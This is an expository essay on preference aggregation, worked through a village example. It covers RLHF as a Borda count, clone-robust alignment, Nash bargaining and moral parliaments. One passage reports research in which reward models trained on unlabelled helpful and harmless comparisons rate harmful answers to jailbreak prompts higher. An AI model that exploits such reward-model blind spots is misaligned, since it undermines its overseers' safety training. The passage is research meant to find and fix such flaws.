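Some AI developers have used something close to a Borda count without setting out to hold a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A program fits a number $u$ to each answer so as to predict their choices, usually with the formula

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}},$$

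and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when people's choices depend on information the program lacks, such as who is choosing. It proves that the fitted numbers rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, which it defines as the average probability that people choose an answer over the alternatives. At the best fit, the formula predicts the correct average for each answer, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the numbers from growing without limit. A higher number always means a higher predicted average, so the answers that people choose more often get higher numbers. If we asked the villagers to compare their options in pairs, they would choose the Dam 2/3 of the time, the Channel 1/2 and Leave 1/3, so the program would rank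 the Dam first.

This can harm minorities with a lot at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most students and much worse for the few who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank options by people's average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

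The researchers tested the problem on real comparisons. In half of them, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one, but the data didn't label which was which. They then tested the trained program on pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a chatbot into doing harm. It scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 4% when trained only on the harmlessness data and 52% when trained only on the helpfulness data. The researchers also tried fitting a range of possible values to each answer and judging the answer by the bottom of its range. The best version of this cut the rate from 25% to 13% and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

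The match with Borda depends on having plenty of comparisons for every pair and being free to give each answer any score. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when there is a majority cycle, the top-ranked answer can depend on which comparisons are in the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that real systems calculate scores from features of the answers, so the scores can't be adjusted separately. Such a system can rank one answer above another even though everybody prefers the second, which a true Borda count never does. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This amounts to ranking answers by the number of pairwise contests they win, and the Dam would still win at the spring.

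Clones matter here because chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of reader, who valued food, art and romance differently. Under the standard method, descriptions of romance rated highest at first, but descriptions of art rated highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. The ratings hardly changed when they weighted each description by how much of the space of possible descriptions lay closest to it, a measure much like MacAskill's. They proved that this weighting always works if small differences between answers have only small effects on people's choices, so that someone choosing between two near-copies picks each about half the time. The villagers break this assumption because they all choose Route 1 over Route 2.

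Developers can also choose a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows how to do this by changing the formula for the errors that the program minimises. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, aims for a maximal lottery instead of scoring each answer.

### Voting on policies

Voting is harder when people are choosing a policy, because there can be far too many to list. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, found a way to vote on them all. In their model, everyone agrees about the possible states of the world and how actions change them, but people value the results differently. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. A policy's Borda score from one person is the fraction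 of the shape's volume taken up by policies that person likes less.

In the spring example, the village makes one decision, so a policy is a lottery over the three actions. These lotteries form a triangle with one action at each corner. Ana prefers the Channel to any lottery in which Leave has less than 70% of the probability that doesn't go to the Channel, and these lotteries cover 70% of the triangle. The Channel gets 0.7 from Ana and, by the same reasoning, 0.7 from Ben and 0.8 from Chen, for a total of 2.2. The Dam gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and Leave gets 1. No other lottery has a higher total, so the Channel wins.

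The villagers have still only given rankings, but these now cover lotteries as well as plain actions. Ana's ranking of lotteries shows how close the Channel comes to her favourite. Her choice of scale doesn't affect the result, but the list of actions still does. If the list had three sites for the Dam, and each villager scored all three the same, the Channel's total would fall to 1.83 and the Dam would overtake it.

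Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated problem in which an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse and scored outcomes on very different scales. Adding up their scores produced a policy that almost ignored one of them. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for that policy and 0.02 for the Borda policy. The plurality policy served one person and neglected nearly everyone else. No fast algorithm can even get reliably close to the best plurality score unless P equals NP, which is widely believed to be false.

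They also proved that, however many people there are, there is always a policy that each person likes at least as much as 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. The Channel does better, since each villager likes it at least as much as 70% of all policies.

These results depend on everyone agreeing about how the world works. Ana and Ben can use the same triangle for a single decision because its corners are actions. If they were choosing a ten-year policy, they would disagree about which states exist and how often the policy would lead to them, so they would have two different shapes to measure. They would need to measure the policies using only the actions and observations they share.

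## Nash bargaining over actions

A vote doesn't measure how close the Channel comes to being everyone's favourite, and adding up scores requires a common unit, which the villagers don't have. Nash bargaining multiplies people's gains instead of adding them, so it can use the scores without a common unit.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way and asked which bargain they should expect to reach. The answer starts from the disagreement point, which is the list of scores that people would get without a bargain. Let $u_i(x)$ be person $i$'s score for a lottery $x$ over the actions, and let $d_i$ be their score at the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the lottery that maximises

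$$\big(u_1(x)-d_1\big)\times\big(u_2(x)-d_2\big)\times\dots\times\big(u_n(x)-d_n\big)$$

among the lotteries that leave nobody worse off than at the disagreement point.

Suppose that without a bargain each villager would get their worst score, which is 0. The Channel's product is then 7 × 7 × 8 = 392, while the Dam and Leave each have a product of 0 because somebody gains nothing from them. Lotteries do no better, so the Nash solution is to choose the Channel with certainty. For example, a 90% chance of the Channel and a 10% chance of the Dam gives expected scores of 6.3 for Ana, 7.3 for Ben and 8.2 for Chen, with a product of about 377.

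### Nash's four conditions

Nash didn't start from the product. He listed conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet and proved that only the product meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states the conditions for any number of people:

- The bargain is Pareto-efficient.
- If the available scores and the disagreement point would look the same with the people swapped around, everyone gains equally. This is the symmetry condition.
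- Changing the zero or the unit of somebody's scale makes no difference to the bargain. This is scale invariance.
- If the group strikes out options that it wasn't going to choose, and the disagreement point stays the same, it still makes the same choice.

Economists often call the last condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It differs from Arrow's independence condition, which is about voters changing their rankings while the list of options stays fixed.

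We can illustrate the proof with the villagers' numbers. Scale invariance allows us to divide Ana's and Ben's scores by 7 and Chen's by 8, so that the Channel is worth 1 to each of them. The Channel's total is now 3, the Dam's is about 2.68 and Leave's is about 1.43, so no lottery has a total above 3. Next, we imagine a longer list that offers every combination of gains adding up to 3 or less. Swapping the villagers would not change this list, so by symmetry and efficiency they should each get 1, which is what the Channel gives them. When we remove the imaginary options, the Channel is still available, so by the fourth condition it is still the right choice.

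The argument works for any lottery that maximises the product. Once we rescale utilities so that this lottery is worth 1 to everybody, no other option can have a higher total utility, because shifting a little probability towards that option would raise the product. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the efficiency condition isn't needed if we instead require everyone to do better than at the disagreement point.

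Nash meant the solution as a prediction of what two rational and equally skilled bargainers would agree on. Kıbrıs explains that we can also read it as the kind of advice an arbitrator might give. The prediction has some support in game theory, where two people who take turns making offers end up close to the Nash solution if they are patient enough.

### No common unit

If Ana used a scale from 0 to 100, the Channel's product would rise from 392 to 3,920, but every other lottery's product would also be ten times as large, so the Channel would still win. If she added 50 to all her scores, her score at the disagreement point would also rise by 50, so her gains would stay the same. In general, replacing $u_i$ with $au_i + b$ multiplies every product by $a$. By contrast, when the villagers added up their scores, Ana could switch the result to Leave by using a longer scale.

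This is why people with different world models can use the Nash solution. It depends only on how each person's score for one lottery compares with their own scores for the others, so nobody has to say how much wetland health is worth one point of the spirit's peace.

In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on the utility scales Nash chose, but those scales are arbitrary. Doubling all of Jack's numbers wouldn't change the solution, so this doesn't mean Bill did better.

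The price of scale invariance is that the rule, like variance voting, can't take strength of feeling into account.

The Nash solution does imply weights for adding up scores, though. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, points out that we can work backwards from any efficient option a group picks to weights that would have led to it. In the villagers' case, the weights are 1/7 each for Ana's and Ben's points and 1/8 for Chen's, as in the proof. These weights depend on how much each person gains, so they would change with the list of options or the disagreement point.

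A group can also give some people more influence than others by raising each gain to a power:

$$\big(u_1(x)-d_1\big)^{p_1}\times\dots\times\big(u_n(x)-d_n\big)^{p_n}.$$

The weights $p_i$ might stand for bargaining power or for the number of people who hold each view. If Ben and Chen each have a weight of 1, the villagers choose the Channel for certain whenever Ana's weight is between about 0.68 and 4.67. If her weight were lower, she would have to accept some chance of the Dam, and if it were higher, she would get some chance of Leave. Unlike the weights in a sum of utilities, these weights mean the same thing whatever scale each person's utility is measured on.

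### What happens without a bargain

So far we have assumed that every villager gets 0 if they don't reach a bargain. Changing this disagreement point changes the result, even though everyone's scores for the actions stay the same.

| Without a bargain | Scores for Ana, Ben and Chen | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their worst score | 0, 0, 0 | Channel |
| The village leaves the spring alone | 10, 0, 0 | Leave |
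| A random villager's favourite wins | 3.3, 6.7, 6.7 | 74% Channel, 26% Dam |

If the village would otherwise leave the spring alone, any change would lower Ana's score, so Leave is the only option that makes nobody worse off. Ben and Chen get nothing, although both would gain a great deal from the Channel.

If the villagers' fallback is to draw a name and do what that person likes best, there is a one-third chance of Leave and a two-thirds chance of the Dam. Ben can expect 6.67 from the draw, so choosing the Channel for certain gains him only 0.33. A lottery with a 26% chance of the Dam and a 74% chance of the Channel raises his gain to 1.11 and still leaves Ana better off than the draw would. The Nash product is 3.81 for this lottery and 1.63 for the certain Channel.

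The choice of disagreement point can therefore determine the result. Nash avoided this difficulty by assuming that neither person can affect the other without the other's consent, so Bill and Jack can each keep their own things if they don't agree. The villagers don't have that option because whatever happens to a shared spring affects all of them. Leaving the spring alone isn't a neutral disagreement point either, because it is Ana's favourite option.

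They may not even agree on what would happen without a bargain. Suppose Ana expects the quarrel to drag on with nobody digging, while Ben expects the regional government to step in and build the Dam. Each then expects to score 10 without a bargain, so neither has any reason to make one. If their expectations were reversed, with Ana expecting the Dam and Ben and Chen expecting Leave, all three would expect to score 0 and the Nash solution would be the Channel. No single action gives everyone 0, so the first row of the table can't happen in any one person's model, though it can still accurately show what people with different models expect.

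Milder optimism can also prevent a bargain. If Ana and Ben are each 75% sure of getting their favourite, and otherwise expect their least favourite, each expects a score of 7.5. A lottery would have to give them 15 points in total to match what they expect, but none gives more than 14.

People who agree about what would physically happen can still value it differently. Suppose everyone knows that the spring would stay as it is, but Ana believes that a long quarrel beside it would upset the spirit. If she scores a breakdown at 6 instead of 10, she now has something to gain from a bargain, and the Nash solution becomes an 89% chance of the Channel and an 11% chance of Leave. Ben can't check her 6, which depends on a hidden variable in her model. (She might have reasons to overstate it, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on people's reports.)

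### Bargaining from the best each person could hope for

Some economists reject Nash's fourth condition because the best result a person could have hoped for seems relevant to what they should settle for. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with the condition that if new options improve the best result one person could hope for, but not anyone else's, that person doesn't end up worse off. With two people, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution takes both the same fraction of the way from the disagreement point to the best each could get without leaving the other worse off than with no bargain. With more people, Kıbrıs's version makes the smallest such fraction as large as possible. It doesn't need a common unit either. When the villagers' disagreement point is 0, it selects the Channel, which takes Ana and Ben 70% of the way and Chen 80%. When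 the disagreement point is a random villager's favourite, it selects a 77% chance of the Channel and a 23% chance of the Dam, which is close to the Nash solution. Treutlein objects that it can give too little weight to people who want the same thing. If two of three people have identical values and there is a surplus to divide, it gives half to their shared values and half to the third person's, whereas the Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared values.

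The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give worse outcomes to people who are averse to risk. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union negotiating with a country that wants to join but would like to keep high tariffs on European goods. If neither side minds risk, the Nash solution sets the tariff halfway between their preferred rates. If the country becomes averse to risk, with its utility rising as the square root of the tariff, the Nash tariff falls to a third of the way from the EU's preferred rate to the country's, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff falls to 38% of the way.

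Something similar would happen to Ana if she scored the Channel at 9 instead of 7, meaning that she would give it up only for a gamble with at least a 90% chance of Leave. With a random villager's favourite as the disagreement point, the Dam's share of the Nash lottery would rise from 26% to 33%. Because she would like the Channel more, she could accept a higher chance of the Dam and still be better off than at the disagreement point, and the rule would raise that chance to increase Ben's and Chen's gains.

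People can disagree about which rule is fair as well as about what to do. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) discusses a game in which two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In the paper's version, Bach gives the higher total score, Stravinsky is better for whoever does worse, and tossing a coin maximises the Nash product. The paper also reports that AI agents trained separately with different ideas of fairness often failed to cooperate when they met. The villagers would have to agree on a rule, as well as a disagreement point, before they could bargain.

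### Bargains between moral theories

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the weighted Nash solution to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory's weight is the person's confidence in it, as in MacAskill and colleagues' votes. Counting a theory once with 40% confidence gives the same result as counting it as two identical copies with 20% each, because $g^{0.2} \times g^{0.2} = g^{0.4}$ for any gain $g$.

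Theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, which is what the disagreement point is meant to represent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities. One gives each theory the worst score it assigns to any available option, and another follows a theory picked at random, using the weights as probabilities. The disagreement point could also come from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best apart from moral considerations.

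Using the worst available scores can let a hopeless option change the result. In one example, a grant-maker is undecided between a theory on which all sentient animals count and one on which only humans do.

| Grant | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

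Suppose the two theories have equal weight. Without the rat experiments, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. If the rat experiments are on the list, the first theory's worst score drops to −50. Cash now wins with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease. A grant that nobody would ever choose has changed the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using only the efficient options to work out the worst scores, which solves the problem. (All three of the villagers' actions are efficient, so both methods give them 0.)

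When there are only two options and the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, the Nash solution is to draw lots, giving each theory's favourite a probability equal to the theory's weight. Without the Channel on their list, the villagers would have drawn lots with a two-thirds chance of the Dam and a one-third chance of Leave.

A good compromise changes this. Suppose one option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another has these values reversed, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution is the compromise whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Ana's and Ben's scores are ten times as large but follow the same pattern, which is why the Channel does so well.

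### Bundling decisions together

The Nash solution can depend on whether a person considers her decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is equally confident in two theories. According to a utilitarian theory, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is far more valuable than helping the homeless. According to common-sense morality, the killing is much worse, and helping the homeless is slightly better. Each cell gives the utilitarian score and then the common-sense score.

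| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the choices separately, each has two options on which the theories disagree, so she tosses a fair coin for each, and both theories get an average score of 0. If she takes them together, she can let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is nearly perfect on both theories. This combination is the Nash solution, with a product of 19 × 19 = 361 when measured from the worst efficient scores of −10. It gives each theory a score of 9, which is 9 points more than the average from bargaining over the choices separately.

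Bundling all of Jenny's decisions would let each side give way on whatever matters least to it, but nobody can list every decision they will ever face. People therefore have to consider a few at a time, and there is no obvious way to choose which ones to group together. The villagers might get one answer about the spring if they bargain over it alone, and another if they also bargain over the repair of the school. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious fault, because a practical method should give much the same answer however we divide up our decisions.

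They argue that adding up scores avoids the fault as long as the theories treat the decisions as separate. That is true if the scales stay fixed. If Jenny rescaled the scores for each decision so that both theories had the same range, each choice taken alone would be a tie, and she would again find the best combination only by bundling the decisions.

### Tossing a coin instead of compromising

Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising the weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Logarithms rise more and more slowly, so the Nash rule favours options that do reasonably well on every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with James, who has money to give away and can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals. If each dollar does as much good as the last on both theories, then adding up the scores would lead him to give everything to one cause,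 unless the two tied exactly. Under the Nash solution, with the worst scores as the disagreement point, he splits the money in proportion to his confidence in the two theories.

Many people would like the answer that James should split the money, but the rule rates this no higher than tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to whichever cause wins. Both plans have the same expected scores, which are all the rule uses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be content with the coin toss.

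This use of lotteries also explains how Nash bargaining gets around Harsanyi's theorem, which required the group to rank lotteries by expected utility. A group that does so never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible results, because an average can't be higher than every number in it. When the villagers have only the Dam and Leave to choose from, their Nash solution is a lottery that Nash bargaining ranks strictly above either action alone, which no fixed set of weights could do.

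### Is a weighted sum better?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than an approach like variance voting, which adds up rescaled scores. Their main reasons are the trouble with bundling and the indifference between a compromise and a coin toss. They think the best argument for bargaining is that it limits fanaticism, in which a theory that someone is almost sure is false determines their choices because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. For example, a person might devote their life to helping insects, despite being almost sure that insects can't suffer, because there are so many of them.

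With two options and the worst scores as the disagreement point, the favourite of a theory with 1% of the weight is chosen 1% of the time, however high the stakes are on that theory. But this protection also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that, on the 1% theory, no agreement is exactly as bad as the other theory's favourite. The Nash solution will then be the 1% theory's favourite if, on the 99% theory, no agreement is worse than that option by more than 99 times the difference in value between the two options. In that case, the 99% theory has so much to lose from a breakdown that it has almost no bargaining power.

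The later journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is less negative and leaves the choice between the two methods open.

Treutlein gives a reason to prefer bargaining when the parties are separate people who can refuse to take part. Adding up rescaled scores can leave somebody worse off than they would have been with no agreement. For example, if the village would otherwise leave the spring alone, variance voting makes Ana 3 points worse off by choosing the Channel. She would have no reason to accept the method, whereas a Nash bargain never leaves anyone worse off than no agreement would. This matters less when the parties are one person's moral theories, since theories can't refuse to take part. For the villagers, it matters only if Ana is entitled to block any change she doesn't agree to.

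### Giving each side its own share

When the thing in dispute can be divided, an obvious disagreement point is for each side to spend its own share as it likes. A member of a team that built a moral parliament tool, which divides a charity budget among different worldviews, reported that the team had tried this with Nash bargaining and that bargains were rare. Each worldview usually had an option that suited it well, so it did better by spending its share on that option than by accepting any change. When the team measured gains from a neutral zero instead, the tool found compromises, but many worldviews would have done better with their own share of the budget.

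The same person gave an example of how much the choice of disagreement point can matter. Measured from the way things are going now, option A is worth 2 to one worldview and 10 to another, while option B is worth 4 and 6. Option B wins because the product of its gains is 24, against 20 for A. The worst possible outcome is 10,000 points below the current course for the first worldview, because it cares about suffering everywhere, but only 2 points below it for the second. Measured from that outcome, option A wins by about 120,000 to 80,000. The first worldview's preference for B now hardly affects the result, because choosing B raises its gain only from 10,002 to 10,004 instead of doubling it from 2 to 4.

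Some philosophers think dividing the budget is the right result anyway. In Plant (2022), *Wheeling and dealing*, each moral theory starts with a share of a person's resources proportional to the person's confidence in it, and representatives of the theories can then trade. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a bargaining approach that supports proportional giving, and point out that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. If the starting shares are fair, finding nothing to trade isn't a failure.

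The villagers can't each take a third of the spring, but they could each get a third of the chances, as in the random draw in the table above. Unlike the worldviews in the tool, they would all gain by bargaining instead of accepting the draw, because the Channel is much better for everyone than a gamble between the Dam and Leave.

### Which compromise people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgments are closer to the Nash product or to a sum. They asked American adults to imagine that their local health department was choosing between three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waiting times, shorten journeys, lengthen lives or make medical visits cheaper. Participants chose the best compromise.

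In one case, a proposal saved two groups $101 on each visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The unequal proposal had the higher total (203 against 153), but the equal one had the higher product (132,651 against 10,201). The remaining proposal was worse on both measures.

The main scenarios used only the numbers 1, 51 and 101. The researchers generated 19,657 such scenarios, and the proposal with the highest sum differed from the one with the highest product in just 162 of them (0.8%). With random numbers from 1 to 101, the two proposals differed about 17% of the time. The researchers showed some participants only the numbers. Others saw charts in which the proposal with the highest sum had the largest area, charts in which the proposal with the highest product had the largest volume, or both. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants.

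| Choices where the rules disagreed | Numbers only | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the Nash product | 116 of 216 (54%) | 145 to 165 of 216 (67–76%) |
| Favoured by the sum | 37 of 216 (17%) | 24 to 38 of 216 (11–18%) |

Participants chose the proposal with the highest sum less often than the one third expected from guessing. They preferred the proposal with the highest product whichever charts they saw, including the charts designed to suit the sum. Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Whenever the two measures ranked different proposals first, participants preferred the one with the highest product, however large the penalty. They also preferred it to the proposal that was best for the worst-off group.

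The results without charts are less reliable. When the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, participants chose it in only 56 of 132 responses (42%) without charts, compared with 64–76% with charts. Some participants probably struggled with the numbers.

The experiment is good evidence that people like balanced compromises, but it didn't test bargaining without a common unit. Every group in a scenario gained the same kind of thing, such as dollars or days, so participants could compare the gains directly. The researchers also kept the disagreement point fixed, so participants didn't have to think about what would happen if the groups failed to agree. Ana, Ben and Chen would probably all find the Channel a fair compromise between their first choices. We can't tell from the experiment whether Ben would still think a bargain was fair if it started from leaving the spring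 alone.

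## Moral parliaments

A moral parliament combines bargaining and voting. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised it for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, imagines that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain with one another for support and then vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides.

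Suppose someone assigns 90% probability to egoism, the view that people should pursue their own good, and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that they should maximize total happiness. The utilitarian delegates would lose most votes, but they could trade their influence on many issues for getting their way on the few that matter most to them. Bostrom suggests that this person might give some of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

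### Turning votes into chances

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose a rule called proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, the delegates may swap votes on one motion for votes on another, suggest new options or agree to back a compromise. A lottery then picks the winner, and each option's chance equals its share of the votes:

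$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \frac{\text{votes for } a}{\text{all votes}}.$$

Under plurality voting, a party with 51% of the votes can ignore everybody else. Under proportional chances voting, it has a 49% chance of losing, so it has a reason to look for an option that the others would also vote for. Even a party with 10% of the votes has bargaining power if it would otherwise vote for an option that the rest dislike.

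In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She divides her credence among four views. On Human Welfare, only people matter. Vertebrate Welfare adds many animals, including pigs, but gives clams negligible weight. Animal Welfare includes clams too. The No Pork view forbids pork.

| View | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
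| Human Welfare | 40 | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| No Pork | 20 | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Kira would order the pork pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, since it has a 50% chance of being so. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it, but they add that the example has too little detail for a formal answer.

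However, the delegates would find it hard to agree on the curry if they bargained over only one dinner. Kira would enjoy it least of the three dishes, so it is the worst option on the Human Welfare view. The 40 Human Welfare delegates would lose by agreeing to it unless the other delegates conceded something to them in another decision.

The Human Welfare delegates might agree to the linguine instead. Suppose they score the pork pie at 10, the linguine at 7 and the curry at 0. Suppose also that the No Pork delegates are happy with either the linguine or the curry, and plan to vote for the curry. With no deal, the pork pie has a 40% chance and the linguine and the curry have 30% each, which gives the Human Welfare delegates an expected score of 6.1. If they and the No Pork delegates all switch to the linguine, its chance rises to 90% and their expected score to 6.3. Only the 10 Animal Welfare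 delegates, who object to clams about as strongly as to pork, would lose.

### The villagers' parliament

At the spring, we can give Ana, Ben and Chen one vote each. If they make no deal, the vote amounts to drawing a villager's name at random, with a two-thirds chance of the Dam and a one-third chance of Leave. Each would do better if all three voted for the Channel.

| Votes | Ana's score | Ben's score | Chen's score |
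|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for their favourite | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Everyone votes for the Channel | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Ana votes for Leave, the others for the Channel | 8 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Ben votes for the Dam, the others for the Channel | 4.7 | 8 | 8.7 |

Plurality, pairwise majority and the Borda count all chose the Dam, so the parliament finds a compromise that those methods did not. But the villagers need a binding deal. If Ben and Chen are going to vote for the Channel anyway, Ana gains a point by voting for Leave, and Ben could gain a point the same way. If everyone reasons like this, they end up back in the first row.

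In *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons propose a voting method called MaxParC, which lets voters make deals through their ballots. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and their approval depends on how many others approve. A rating of 30 means "I approve this if fewer than 30% of voters don't". The organisers work out who approves what, then draw one ballot at random. The winner is whichever of that voter's approved options has the most approvals overall.

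Suppose each villager gives 100 to their favourite, 30 to the Channel and 0 to the option they like least. Each villager is a third of the electorate, so a rating of 30 means "I approve only if both of the others do". All three then approve the Channel, and it wins whichever ballot they draw. If Ana lowers her rating for the Channel to 0, the others stop approving it too, leaving her with the lottery worth 3.3 to her, so she no longer has any reason to back out.

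### The lottery that nobody holds

Bostrom and Newberry and Ord imagine that the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes then wins. The delegates still have a reason to compromise, and Kira avoids the risk that a lottery would pick a dinner almost every delegate opposed.

This can undo part of what the delegates agreed. If each villager had many delegates, Ben's and Chen's delegates could keep some of their votes for the Dam. The Nash solution starting from a random villager's favourite was a 74% chance of the Channel and a 26% chance of the Dam. If the delegates divided their votes in these proportions, the Channel would win outright. Ben would get 7 instead of the 7.8 his delegates had bargained for, and Ana would get 7 instead of 5.2.

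The pretence can also let an unpopular option win. If Kira's delegates made no deal and the No Pork delegates voted for the curry, the pork pie would win by 40 votes to 30 and 30, although 60 delegates consider it wrong. If those 60 knew that the dish with the most votes would win, they could unite behind one of the other dishes. If they expected a lottery, they would have less reason to unite, because the pork pie's chance would be 40% either way.

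Newberry and Ord say they can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know the real voting rule, but concede that members of a real parliament would find out, at least over time. Ben and Chen hold two of the three votes, so once they know that the option with the most votes wins, they can build the Dam without offering Ana anything.

Real people who want the incentive to compromise therefore have to hold a real lottery. The lottery has no downside when everyone votes for the same compromise, since that compromise then has a 100% chance of winning. But if the talks fail, the village has to accept the result, even if that is Leave when two of the three villagers wanted the Dam.

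Even a real lottery isn't enough to produce compromise without some way to enforce deals. Heitzig and Simmons point out that when each voter marks one option and a randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, nobody has an incentive to mark a compromise, even if it is everyone's second choice and a very good one.

### Delegates for people

When the delegates represent people, the villagers need another way to allocate seats. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) explains that seats in an ordinary parliament depend on how many people hold each view, while seats in a moral parliament depend on how likely each theory is to be true. Kira can allocate seats using her own credences, but the village has none, and Ana and Ben disagree about how likely Ana's world model is to be right.

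They could allocate seats by averaging everyone's credences. If each villager is certain of their own world model, each model gets a third of the seats, the same as counting heads. But suppose Ben admits a 10% chance that Ana is right, while she and Chen remain certain. Ana's share rises to 37% and Ben's falls to 30%. Ben would lose influence by admitting doubt, so he would have a reason to hide it. Counting heads avoids this, but makes no attempt to favour the world models that are more likely to be true.

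Another difference is that Kira's delegates can all work from her beliefs about the facts. They may disagree about whether a clam's welfare matters, but they agree on what will happen to the clam. Ana and Ben disagree about what the Channel will do as well as what would be good. Each can still use their own scores to tell whether a deal is an improvement, so the voting works as before. But the villagers' scores may change if they learn something while they bargain. For example, if Ben showed Chen that the Dam would flood some families' fields, a deal that had suited Chen might no longer do so.

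Real people can also make threats. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a comment in which Bostrom says the imaginary delegates should not engage in blackmail. A village can forbid threats, but it can't make them impossible by assumption. If Ben says he will back an even larger dam unless Ana accepts the ordinary one, the others have to judge whether he really wants the larger dam, which depends on his private model of the wetland.

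### Shares of resources instead of seats

Kaczmarek and colleagues give moral theories property instead of votes. As in Plant's earlier scheme, each theory's representative starts with a share of the person's resources, proportional to the person's credence in that theory, and can spend or trade it. If a contract could benefit all the representatives, they choose the Nash bargaining solution, with the disagreement point being the outcome if each spends its share separately.

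Kaczmarek and colleagues start their main argument with a case about Jane, who wants to give away her fortune. On one moral theory she should pay for deworming pills for children abroad, and on another she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, and they think many people would agree.

Adding up the theories' scores would usually send everything to one cause, as it did for James with poverty and animals. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the two scales are comparable and she spends $d$ per cent of her money on deworming, the weighted total is

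$$0.6(100+4d) + 0.4(500-4d) = 260 + 0.8d.$$

This keeps rising as $d$ rises, so deworming should get everything. With resource shares, deworming gets 60%, because neither representative has anything to offer the other.

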